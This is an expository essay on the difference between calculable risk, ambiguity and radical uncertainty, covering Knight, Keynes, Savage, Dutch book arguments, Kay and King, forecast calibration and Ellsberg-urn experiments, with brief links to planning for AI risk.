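# Calculable Risk and Radical Uncertainty in Complex Systems, and What Each Implies for AI Safety Planning

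## Risk, uncertainty and complex systems: the basic terms

Calculable risk is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes and give each one a probability, either from data or from a model they have reason to trust. Radical uncertainty is a situation in which they have neither a complete list of outcomes nor the probabilities. Economists have argued over the difference since the 1920s, and it now also comes up in financial regulation and in planning for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

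An insurer pricing cover for car accidents faces a risk that is close to fully calculable. Suppose the company has records for two million driver-years (one driver insured for one year), and 100,000 of them, or 5 per cent, include an accident. If an average accident costs €4,000, the expected cost of covering one driver for a year is 0.05 × €4,000, or €200, and the company adds something for expenses. The company can't predict which drivers will crash, but it can predict the total closely if it insures many drivers and their accidents are independent. With a million drivers, it can expect 50,000 accidents next year, with a standard deviation (the typical difference between the actual and expected totals) of about 218, less than half of one per cent of the expected total.

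A government planner may have to estimate how likely it is that a kind of AI system not yet built will cause a disaster. The system has no accident record, but the planner can look for a reference class, meaning a set of past cases in which the frequency of disasters serves as an estimate of the probability in the new case. Several sets are possible, such as all AI models released so far or all major new technologies since 1800, and they may give very different frequencies. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, hold that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do, or accurately forecast the harm to others. Yet the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which presupposes that somebody can estimate the probability. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati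 (2025), in *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty*, object that this is often not feasible for AI systems, and give general-purpose systems as the clearest example.

The planner can still answer "3 per cent", but this would be a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses one person's degree of belief, whether or not it is based on a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers use such numbers to model states of opinion, and model learning as updating them. The planner's 3 per cent and the insurer's 5 per cent look alike, but it remains in dispute whether they differ in kind or only in how much evidence supports them.

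### Knight's three kinds of probability

The standard starting point is the work of the American economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all. If everyone foresaw the future, competition would push up the price of labour and materials until costs equalled selling prices. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) observed that the same would happen if people could not foresee particular events, as long as they knew how often such events happened. Champagne makers, for example, lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they include the loss in the price of champagne, as they do wages and glass. Because a predictable loss like this cannot explain profit, Knight looked for another explanation by sorting probabilities according to how people arrive at them.

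Some probabilities come from symmetry. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect knows, without throwing it, that each face has a one in six chance. Knight called this *a priori* probability and thought it practically never occurs in business. Statistical probability is far more common. No one can calculate from first principles how many buildings in a town will burn down, so insurers count past fires. They sort buildings into ever narrower classes to make those in each class as alike as possible.

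Knight called the remaining kind estimates, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory, studies the available figures and forms an opinion about how the expansion will turn out. Symmetry does not give the probability that this opinion is wrong. Statistics do not either, because too few other decisions resemble this one closely enough to tabulate. Knight insisted that business people still put odds on such things, and that they make two separate judgements, one about the outcome and another about how far to trust the first. The second has the form of a probability, a proper fraction, but in his view it does not correspond to any objective probability.

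Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. Something counts as risk if one can group it with similar cases and know how outcomes are distributed within that group. He acknowledged that the boundary is blurred, because nothing is wholly unique and one can always form some group by defining similarity loosely. Different branches of insurance fall all along the scale. Life insurers could calculate probabilities almost as one would for dice, while fire insurers still relied heavily on judgement after defining thousands of classes of building. At the most uncertain end, underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure a coronation against postponement, or guarantee the weather in a place with no weather records.

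Lloyd's is a partial counterexample to the common claim that markets insure risks but not uncertainties. Knight observed that when underwriters estimate competently and cautiously, premiums cover losses on even the strangest policies, because good and bad guesses offset one another. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia report that defenders of the standard economic model, in which everyone always has exact subjective probabilities, cite Lloyd's as proof that any uncertainty is insurable in practice. Their argument depends on having many policies, none of them ruinous. Knight thought that in a single case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the odds are measurable, and he allowed that a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life may really be a single case. A planner concerned with catastrophe is in a similar position.

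The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) drew a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and even the weather is only moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that these had no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had properly calculated the possible gains and losses and weighted each by its probability.

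### Three levels

Keynes's examples combine two different problems. In 1937 everybody could describe a European war but lacked a defensible probability for one. With the obsolescence of an invention, they might also have been unable to describe what would replace it. Separating the two problems gives three levels.

Under calculable risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but cannot justify a single probability for each. Under radical uncertainty, the decision-maker has not thought of some of the possible outcomes. This is called unawareness, and it differs from considering an outcome and judging it unlikely. *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, makes the same division using the terms known knowns,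 known unknowns and unknown unknowns.

Writers use the phrase "radical uncertainty" in different ways, which causes confusion. The economist John Kay, who wrote the book *Radical Uncertainty* with Mervyn King, applies it to any uncertainty that people can neither resolve by learning more nor describe with a well-founded probability distribution. In his 2020 essay on the book's argument, also titled *Radical Uncertainty*, this includes ambiguity. Reserving the phrase for cases where the list of possible outcomes is incomplete has the advantage of separating a war everyone can imagine from an event nobody has imagined.

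Knight's own category of uncertainty is narrower than the radical uncertainty, in this strong sense, that writers often credit to him. The manufacturer with the factory knows well enough that the expansion may make or lose money, in varying amounts. Knight even said that every instance of economic uncertainty can be treated as a choice between a smaller reward expected with more confidence and a larger one expected with less. He mentioned events beyond anyone's imagination only at the end of a list of the ways people differ in handling uncertainty, where he added "for completeness" those "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Barth and Schreft likewise read him as implying, though never stating, that the possible events are known.

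Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, disagree. They take the sentence about "classifying instances" to mean that the decision-maker cannot classify the possible outcomes, and must judge what could happen before assigning probabilities. Knight's remark that competition would remove profit if all the alternative possibilities were known *and* their probabilities could be ascertained is good evidence for their reading, because it makes knowing the possibilities a separate condition from knowing their probabilities. But the sentence they rely on follows a long discussion of how actuaries group buildings, and the "instances" there seem to be the buildings rather than what might happen to them. Knight allowed for incomplete lists of outcomes but did not base his theory on them.

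LeRoy and Singell (1987) read Knight differently in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*. They argue that he accepted subjective probabilities throughout, and that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse because insured people take less care or because the people at highest risk are the most eager to buy insurance. Kay regards this as a rewriting of history. Knight's text gives them some support, since he said that business people form odds and blamed careless behaviour for part of the difficulty of insuring business decisions. But he also called it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that such a judgement is correct, which is hard to reconcile with a theory only about insurance.

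Whatever Knight meant, economists mostly followed the narrower idea. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2017), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction*, find that most discussions of uncertainty in economics deal with possibilities people have already imagined and could in principle assign probabilities to, and neglect those no one has imagined.

### Chance in the world and gaps in knowledge

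The three levels sort situations by what a decision-maker can list and justify. Another common division is by the source of the uncertainty. Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from facts that are settled but unknown to the decision-maker. Knight illustrated the problem with an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that it holds both colours, and if he must bet he will treat them as equally likely. Another knows there are three red balls to each black one and puts the chance of drawing red at 75 per cent. Their estimates differ because the second man knows more. Knight took the uncertainty that remains for the second man to be real indeterminateness, though he granted that a strict determinist would call that ignorance too, since identical dice thrown in the same way should land the same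 way.

The distinction between chance and gaps in knowledge is a poor match for the distinction between calculable risk and the other levels, as a few cases show.

Throwing a fair die is a calculable risk, and each throw is unpredictable because of chance, or something close to it. But the calculation depends on trusting a model in which the die is fair, and a long enough run of sixes would lead anyone to suspect that it is loaded.

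A coin of unknown bias is a case of ambiguity, because the possible outcomes are known but no probability for either is justified. Someone forced to bet on the first toss may give heads a probability of one half, as for a fair coin, but the two cases differ once more tosses are considered. For a fair coin, the chance of two heads running is 1/4. A person who treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely puts it at 1/3, and after seeing ten heads in ten tosses puts the chance of another at 11/12, while for the fair coin it stays at 1/2. Nothing about the coin justifies treating all biases as equally likely, though, and another starting assumption would give other figures. More tosses reduce this ignorance. After 10,000 independent tosses, the observed share of heads has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of at most half a percentage point, so the coin has become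 a calculable risk, although the result of each toss is still a matter of chance.

Pandemics are harder to classify. Kay and King wrote, before COVID-19, that people must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, so the general possibility was known. Kay nevertheless thinks it senseless to ask for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019, which suggests ambiguity. But Barth and Schreft found writers calling COVID-19 a black swan, a grey swan and a white swan, which in their scheme are high-impact events of the unknown-unknown, known-unknown and known-known kind. They class it as black, because an event can be an unknown unknown even to people who had contemplated it, if they badly misunderstood what it would mean. Much of this disagreement comes from how the event is described. "Another pandemic at some point" was a safe expectation, but far fewer people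 had foreseen "a pandemic that closes most of the world's schools".

An invention nobody has conceived is the clearest example of radical uncertainty. Kay's example is the wheel before anyone had thought of it. To assign the wheel a probability, someone would have had to describe it, and anyone who could describe it had already done most of the inventing. One can estimate the probability of "some important invention within fifty years", but not use that estimate to predict what the invention will do or whom it might hurt. This uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, but even unlimited data about existing things might not remove it.

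### Complex systems

Complexity is one reason why people find themselves without odds or without a full list of possible outcomes. Most later writers borrow their description of complexity from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives no formal definition, but roughly describes a complex system as one with many parts "that interact in a nonsimple way". The whole is more than the sum of its parts only in a practical sense, because someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction still finds it "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole". A person may therefore believe that the parts fix everything in principle and still have to study the whole in practice. The related word "emergence", for properties that a whole has and its parts lack, has several rival meanings, some much stronger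 than Simon's practical sense.

The fact that a system is complex does not mean that its dangers are incalculable. Simon's description of complex systems contains nothing about probability. In road traffic, drivers, vehicles, signals and weather interact in ways that nobody can trace in detail, yet accident rates are stable enough for car insurers to use. Simon also thought that scientists can often analyze complex systems, because many consist of subsystems within subsystems that can be studied one level at a time.

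The worry is about systems whose parts adapt to one another. Barth and Schreft argue that in a complex adaptive system, such as modern finance, the set of possible events can itself change in ways nobody can know beforehand, making old probabilities and lists of possible events out of date. Kolt and colleagues apply Simon's description to AI. They point to feedback, such as when developers train new models on the output of earlier ones, and to failures that could spread from an AI system into the infrastructure connected to it.

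The tools a planner can use depend on the level of uncertainty. Under calculable risk, a planner can price a danger, insure against it and set a threshold for its acceptable probability. Under ambiguity, those prices and thresholds become unreliable. An event that nobody has thought of cannot be priced at all, so the planner needs another approach, such as making the system able to survive kinds of shocks nobody has foreseen.

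## Does every uncertainty have a probability?

Many economists and statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They think a person has a probability for every event they can describe, even if no records support it, and that the person's choices show what it is. Knight's uncertainty would then be ordinary risk with a personal probability in place of a statistical one. Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently worked out the first version of this argument, which was based on bets, in the 1920s and 1930s.

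### The sure-loss argument

As Skyrms explains in *Coherence*, de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) treated a person's probability for an event as the value they place on a contract that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose Anna would pay up to €0.60 for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains tomorrow, and would sell the same ticket for anything above €0.60. Her probability of rain is then 60 per cent.

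Suppose Anna would also pay €0.50 for a ticket worth €1 if it does not rain. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects €1.10. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she gets €1 back and loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If her prices were €0.40 and €0.50, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for €0.90, and she would have to pay out €1. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to €1.

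The bookmaker can use the same method if Anna's prices break the rule for adding probabilities. Suppose her price is €0.30 for a ticket on candidate A winning an election, €0.30 for one on candidate B, and €0.50 for one that pays if either wins. The bookmaker sells her the separate tickets for €0.60 and buys the combined ticket from her for €0.50. If A or B wins, she collects €1 and owes €1, and if neither wins, no ticket pays, so she loses €0.10 in every case.

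Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any set of prices that breaks the axioms of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. De Finetti called such prices coherent.

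A person can price a bet without records of past outcomes. Knight's manufacturer, wondering whether to enlarge the factory, could price a ticket that pays if the expansion succeeds, just as a gambler could price one that pays if the roulette ball lands on red.

### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage extended the argument from bets to choices of every kind. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) describes a decision in terms of acts, states of the world and consequences. In one example, someone making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl makes a six-egg omelette if the egg is good but ruins the other five if it is rotten. Using the saucer avoids that danger but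 leaves a saucer to wash.

Savage then proposed seven axioms for how a consistent person would rank acts. One is that the person can rank any two acts, with ties allowed, and that the rankings never run in a circle. Another expresses what he called the sure-thing principle. If someone would prefer one act to another if they knew an event would happen, and also if they knew it would not, they should prefer that act without knowing. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if they had a single probability distribution over the states and a number, called a utility, for how much they value each consequence. They choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

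An observer can therefore infer a belief from a choice. Suppose the cook values each egg in the omelette at 1 point and counts washing a saucer as a loss of 0.1. If the chance of a rotten egg is *p*, breaking the egg into the bowl is worth 6(1 − *p*) on average and using the saucer is worth 5.9 − *p*, so the bowl is better only if *p* is below 2 per cent. A cook with these values who uses the bowl acts as if the chance were below 2 per cent, even if the cook has never thought of a number.

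Savage meant the theory to apply beyond gambling. He criticized frequency-based definitions of probability because they exclude claims such as France being very unlikely to become a monarchy within ten years. He thought such claims were important and could be analyzed using personal probability.

### One price for buying and selling

Anna could lose for certain because she had a single price at which she would either buy or sell. Binmore calls this a very strong assumption in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), and wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it. Dealers normally buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Suppose Anna will buy a rain ticket for €0.40 or less and sell one for €0.60 or more, and has the same prices for tickets on no rain. If she buys both tickets, she pays at most €0.80 and receives €1. If she sells both, she takes in at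 least €1.20 and pays out €1. No bookmaker can make her lose for certain, but her prices are consistent with any probability of rain from 40 to 60 per cent.

Anna can also refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that incoherent prices cause a loss only if somebody places the bets, and that a generous bookmaker could instead buy the tickets from her. At her first pair of prices, €0.60 and €0.50, Anna could sell both tickets for €1.10 and be certain to gain 10 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this in his "Czech Book" argument, a parody that concludes that people ought to break the probability rules. Hájek also showed that the original Dutch Book argument can be rescued by assuming that people should accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, but this does not help against someone who declines to name a fair price.

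Savage's axiom that people can rank any two acts raises the same problem, even when no bookmaker is involved. He suggested testing for a tie by adding a tiny bonus to one act, since an indifferent person would then choose that act. But a person torn between two careers will probably still be torn after an offer of €10 to take one of them. Such a person has not ranked the careers at all, even as equals.

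Savage's axioms imply that he could work out, to any number of decimal places, his own probability that the next American president would be a Democrat, but he admitted that he could do so only roughly. He thought this vagueness was closely connected with the difficulty of defining indifference. He considered assigning probabilities to probabilities, but averaging them produces a single number again. In the later edition he mentioned an idea that other theorists were developing, which was to replace the single distribution with a set of distributions. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay in favour of such sets, distinguishes suspending judgement from holding an exact probability without much confidence; Savage's theorem covers only the case of an exact probability.

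### Coherence and accuracy

Coherent probabilities can be wildly wrong. An engineer who gives a sound bridge a 99 per cent chance of collapsing this year and a 1 per cent chance of standing is as coherent as a colleague who gives the reverse. Binmore stresses that Savage's formal theory contains no test of accuracy. A roulette player who feels lucky may bet consistently on probabilities that differ from those of the wheel, and those bets still satisfy Savage's axioms.

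When a person's beliefs conflict, Savage's theory does not determine which one to give up. Savage imagined someone who thinks that all 32 results of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also that getting at least four heads is likelier than getting heads on both of the first two tosses. These beliefs are inconsistent, because six of the 32 results contain at least four heads, while eight begin with two heads. Most people would keep the belief that all results are equally likely. Savage agreed, but said that the reason must come from knowledge of coins that his theory leaves out.

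Checking for consistency is still useful because, as de Finetti pointed out, people can calculate a probability they find hard to judge from others they find easier. Someone unsure how often two backup pumps will fail together can estimate how often the first fails and how often the second fails when the first has, then multiply the two. But the answer is only as good as those estimates, and a forecaster without relevant experience may only be able to guess them. The planner in the opening example, who put the chance of disaster at 3 per cent, could have said 30 per cent and been just as consistent.

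### Small worlds

Savage's best-known reservation is about the list of states. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Looking before leaping, taken to its limit, would mean listing every possible state of the world and every possible plan for the rest of one's life, then choosing one plan. He called this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead work with what he called a small world, a problem simplified enough that they can look before they leap. He could not give rules for choosing a small world and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience.

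His own example shows how much a small world omits. A man named Jones must choose between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. Each option is really a gamble, although its result is treated as definite in the small world. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country. He will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money, but he will be glad he bought one if inflation is high.

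Savage handled uncertainty about consequences by adding states. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, there are four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. This works only when somebody has thought of the question, so it cannot supply the states that are missing under unawareness, when nobody has.

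Binmore bases his main objection on such cases. In a small world, people can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. But someone who could not examine every possibility in advance may learn something that makes them rethink the whole problem, and Binmore sees no reason why their new probabilities should follow from the old ones by a formula. He says nobody would argue that Newton should have explored the possibility that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up. He compares economists who apply Savage's theory everywhere to people who use flat geometry on a round earth. He does not object to Bayesian statistics where similar starting assumptions have worked well before.

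Binmore reads Savage as restricting his theory to small worlds. Savage's text is somewhat more permissive, since he used the impossible "grand" decision as an ideal and tried to work out when a small problem represents it faithfully. On either reading, his theorem does not show that a person's list of states is good enough. *Presbyter takes Knight*, an editorial about insurance, reaches a similar view from the Bayesian side. It finds that Bayesian methods can handle unprecedented changes in liability claims, and that they fail only because of problems with the sample space, the set of possible outcomes.

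### Kay and King's case against probabilities

John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, complain that economists have carried small-world methods into large worlds. In *Radical Uncertainty* they accept probabilities for roulette and for insurers' mortality tables, but argue that most situations in life involve uncertainty for which historical data give no useful guidance. They say, for example, that in 2000 nobody, including Steve Jobs, knew what a smartphone was, so nobody could have estimated how many people would buy one.

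They distinguish puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a definite answer that enough information would reveal. A mystery is vaguer, and people may disagree about what the question is or what would count as solving it. They also distinguish stationary processes, whose underlying probabilities stay the same over time, from non-stationary ones. Engineers can calculate a satellite's path because the laws of motion do not change. Economic models do worse, partly because businesses and technologies change and partly because people change their behaviour in response to forecasts. Past frequencies may therefore not apply to the current economy.

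Kay and King want decision-makers to ask "What is going on here?" before considering whether a model would help. They call the answer a reference narrative. *Revisiting subjective probabilities*, in the newsletter Blueprint, describes this as an account of the path a person or organisation is on and their realistic expectations for the future, which they revise as they learn more. Kay and King use "risk" for anything that might stop the narrative from unfolding as expected, whether or not it has a probability. For example, a couple who expect to pay off their mortgage before they retire can ask what might prevent it and save in case of illness or unemployment, without estimating how likely either is.

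Their most famous example is the meeting at which President Barack Obama discussed whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Kay explains in *The Point Of Probabilities* that after the intelligence failures over Iraq, the government expected analysts to express their confidence as probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that bin Laden's whereabouts had come up in roughly 40 intelligence reviews by spring 2011. The CIA team leader put the chance he was there as high as 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director of intelligence, said 60 per cent. Most people at the meeting seemed to put it at about 80 per cent, and some put it as low as 40 or even 30.

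Obama called it "50-50" and "a flip of the coin". He later complained that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay and King think he meant only that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he concluded that the odds were about even. Obama's words at the meeting fit either reading, because he added that he could not assume "any greater certainty than that", treating 50-50 as a degree of certainty.

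If the president did mean even odds, he may have discarded useful information. In an interview for KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Friedman said Morell had told the president that he had deliberately set his estimate of 60 per cent a little low, because he remembered the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. Friedman objected that a figure of 50 per cent gave the most weight to the lowest estimates, which were also the least credible.

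How much the disagreement mattered depends on the stakes. If the benefit of a successful raid was four times the harm of a failed one, the raid was worthwhile at any probability above 20 per cent, and every adviser's estimate was higher than that. If the benefit and harm were equal, the threshold was 50 per cent, and some estimates were above it and others below. Rough odds could therefore be enough for a decision, without agreement on one figure. The case is also an odd one for Kay and King to rely on, because whether bin Laden was in the compound was a puzzle in their own sense, with a definite answer that the raid would reveal. The aftermath in Pakistan was much closer to a mystery.

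In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, Sam Savage (2020) defends his father's work against the book. He agrees that nobody can model an economy as they would a game of dice. But he thinks people can learn how uncertainty behaves from small models, much as they can learn about flight from a paper aeroplane. He worries that readers will take the book as permission to tell stories instead of analyzing problems. He has found that many statisticians and economists cannot build the simplest model of a game-board spinner, so he doubts that radical uncertainty explains every bad forecast. Narratives can mislead people too. Kay himself attributes the failures in Iraq to officials who allowed too little challenge to a prevailing narrative.

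### Having to act anyway

A common reply to Knight's followers is that they have to act, and their actions imply probabilities whether they like it or not. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made this case in a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong. In *Knightian uncertainty*, he suggests that people dislike having decisions compared to bets because they associate bets with con artists, whose offers they are wise to refuse. But the bets he has in mind come with every decision. Even someone who waits or gathers more information is in effect betting that waiting will work out better than acting now.

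Soares also denies that caution requires a special kind of uncertainty. Given a choice between a certain $100 and a gamble that pays $101 unless a thousand-sided die lands on 1, in which case he loses $898, he would take the $100. The gamble pays slightly more on average, but losing $898 would hurt him more than an extra dollar would please him. He accounts for that in his utilities and keeps the ordinary probability of one in a thousand. To allow for surprises, he would give some probability to "something I haven't thought of" and expect his other estimates to change.

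This is a good answer to the view that refusing to give a number is neutral. A regulator who will not estimate the probability that a new chemical is harmful, but lets companies sell it, has acted as if the danger were small enough to accept. But the choice does not reveal a single probability. The cook who broke the egg into the bowl seemed to believe that the chance of a rotten one was below 2 per cent. If the cook minds washing up by 0.5 points instead of 0.1, the same choice fits any probability below 10 per cent. An observer can infer a unique distribution only from a complete set of preferences that satisfies Savage's axioms, and whether people have or need such preferences is the point in dispute.

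A probability for Soares's catch-all, like a probability for "some important invention within fifty years", gives no idea of what the effects would be. A firm that knows how often its past projects met serious surprises still cannot compare two new projects by expected utility, because it does not know how bad the surprises would be in each.

### Scoring the numbers

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander relies less on betting and more on the usefulness of numbers. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* begins with their use in communication. If experts say that people are "unlikely" to land on Mars before 2050, a space agency cannot tell whether they mean 5 per cent or 25, and it might plan differently in the two cases. People already accept the word "unlikely", and Alexander thinks a percentage expresses the same kind of judgement more clearly.

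He also rejects the complaint that a precise figure implies a lot of knowledge. He would give 50 per cent for the fair coin, the coin of unknown bias, and an unknown process whose results someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The number describes the balance between outcomes, and people can ask how much evidence supports it. He points out that "no" also leaves out the amount of evidence, since it is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which many good studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever suggested.

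Alexander's strongest evidence is that forecasters can test their numbers against results. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a very good record, might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17 per cent. Nobody can check that figure from one presidency. But if about 17 per cent of all the events to which they give that figure happen, the forecasters are well calibrated, and a trader who uses their numbers should do better than one who picks numbers at random. Alexander cites studies finding that forecasters are often well calibrated, and that rounding the best forecasters' numbers to the nearest ten, such as from 23 per cent to 20, makes their forecasts worse.

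One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For events that happen 17 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always says 17 per cent will average about 0.141, one who always says 22 per cent about 0.144, and one who always says 50 per cent exactly 0.25. The 50 per cent forecast is easy to recognise as poor, but telling 17 from 22 takes far more data, because luck on individual questions changes the scores by much more than the small average difference between the two forecasts. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error after about 900 independent questions.

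Scoring forecasts against outcomes can show that subjective probabilities contain information even when they were not initially based on a frequency, which seriously undermines the claim that all such numbers are meaningless. Scoring works best on questions that resemble many others and resolve soon. A forecaster's good record on elections and oil prices supports their forecast of an unusual event decades away only if the same skill carries over.

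Alexander's treatment of complete ignorance is weaker. He says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50 per cent, though he adds that everyone knows enough to move away from that figure. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks the idea that ignorance means 50 per cent, and the sure-loss argument shows why the idea fails as a general rule. Suppose someone knows nothing about the colour of a ball and so gives 50 per cent each to red, blue and green. They would pay €0.50 for each of three tickets, one per colour, that pays €1 if the ball is that colour, and so spend €1.50 to get back at most €1. To have coherent probabilities, they must first decide how to divide up the possibilities, and their ignorance gives them no basis for deciding.

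### What each side has shown

Someone can give every event a single probability and still keep much of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty* (2015) represents uncertainty as a belief about the unknown parameter that governs a person's future income. Suppose two workers each think they have a 50 per cent chance of a good year. One knows that each year is like the toss of a fair coin. The other thinks it equally likely that the trade is healthy, with good years 80 per cent of the time, or in decline, with good years only 20 per cent of the time. The chance of at most two good years in the next ten is about 5 per cent for the first worker and about 34 per cent for the second. Both would pay the same for a bet that next year will be good, but the second has reason to save much more.

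Much of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty can therefore be kept as a difference in how firmly evidence supports a probability. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage gave good reasons why exact odds should obey the rules of probability, and forecasting records show that such odds can be informative. But they did not show that anyone must have exact odds, since a person whose price for buying a bet is lower than their price for selling it can avoid every sure loss. Kay and King are right that calculations cover only the possibilities somebody has listed, but they have not shown that rough odds are useless on a definite question, such as whether a man is in a house. The hardest cases are events unlike any that forecasters have been scored on. People can state probabilities for these events, but they have little way of telling whether 3 per cent is a better estimate than 30 per cent.

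## Deciding with several probabilities, or with an incomplete list of outcomes

Savage's theory has no rule for a person who has to choose but will not commit to a single probability. Since the 1960s, economists, statisticians and philosophers have developed theories for people who know something about the odds but not enough to settle on one number. Many of them respond to a puzzle about an urn from the economist Daniel Ellsberg.

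### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays €100. People first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black. They then choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow. People usually choose red in the first pair and black or yellow in the second, which are the bets whose chances they know (30 in 90 and 60 in 90).

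No single probability for black fits both choices. The prizes are equal, so someone who prefers red to black must think black is less likely than red, which puts its probability below one third. The bet on red or yellow wins unless the ball is black, so its chance of winning is 1 minus the probability of black. The bet on black or yellow has a chance of exactly two thirds, so someone who prefers it must put the probability of black above one third. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow now wins either way.

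Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people deliberately choose like this, and that a simple rule can describe their choices. He had tried his examples on leading decision theorists, including Savage, who broke his own axioms and stood by his choices. A minority chose the bet with unknown odds both times, which breaks the axioms in the opposite direction, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

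### How common the preference is

*A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) surveys 40 experiments with urns like Ellsberg's. The share of people who avoided the unknown odds ranged from 8 to 93 per cent and averaged about 57. In experiments designed to exclude people who were indifferent, the average was 51 per cent.

Some of these people may have distrusted the experimenter, who could have filled the urn to make them lose. To rule this out, Oechssler and Roomets had participants hammer nails into a board, then bounced rubber balls off the nails to determine the mix of colours, so nobody could know it in advance. About 40 per cent still avoided the unknown odds, and about 25 per cent sought them out. The share avoiding them was similar in a comparison group where the experimenters could have fixed the mix. But Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, found that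 people preferred the ambiguous bet once nobody else had better information than they did. So it is unclear how much of the usual preference for known odds comes from suspicion.

The design of an experiment can also hide ambiguity aversion. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let people choose which events to bet on and found that a large majority were neutral to ambiguity. But someone who can choose the colour can mentally toss a coin between black and yellow, which gives a known one in three chance of winning whatever the mix of the two colours. Experiments that ask for several choices and pay for one at random offer a similar hedge. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimate that about half of ambiguity-averse people treat such a series of choices as one problem, which can make them look neutral.

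Individual choices are only moderately stable. In *Intertemporal stability of uncertainty preferences*, Duersch, Römer and Roth (2017) found that 57 per cent of urn choices stayed the same over two months, compared with 75 per cent when people chose again immediately. The underlying attitudes seem steadier. In *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) followed almost 2,200 Dutch adults through six rounds of bets on the stock market between 2018 and 2021. After allowing for errors, they found no systematic change in people's attitudes. They sorted people into four groups, each 20 to 30 per cent of the sample: nearly neutral to ambiguity, averse to it, attracted to it, and too erratic to tell.

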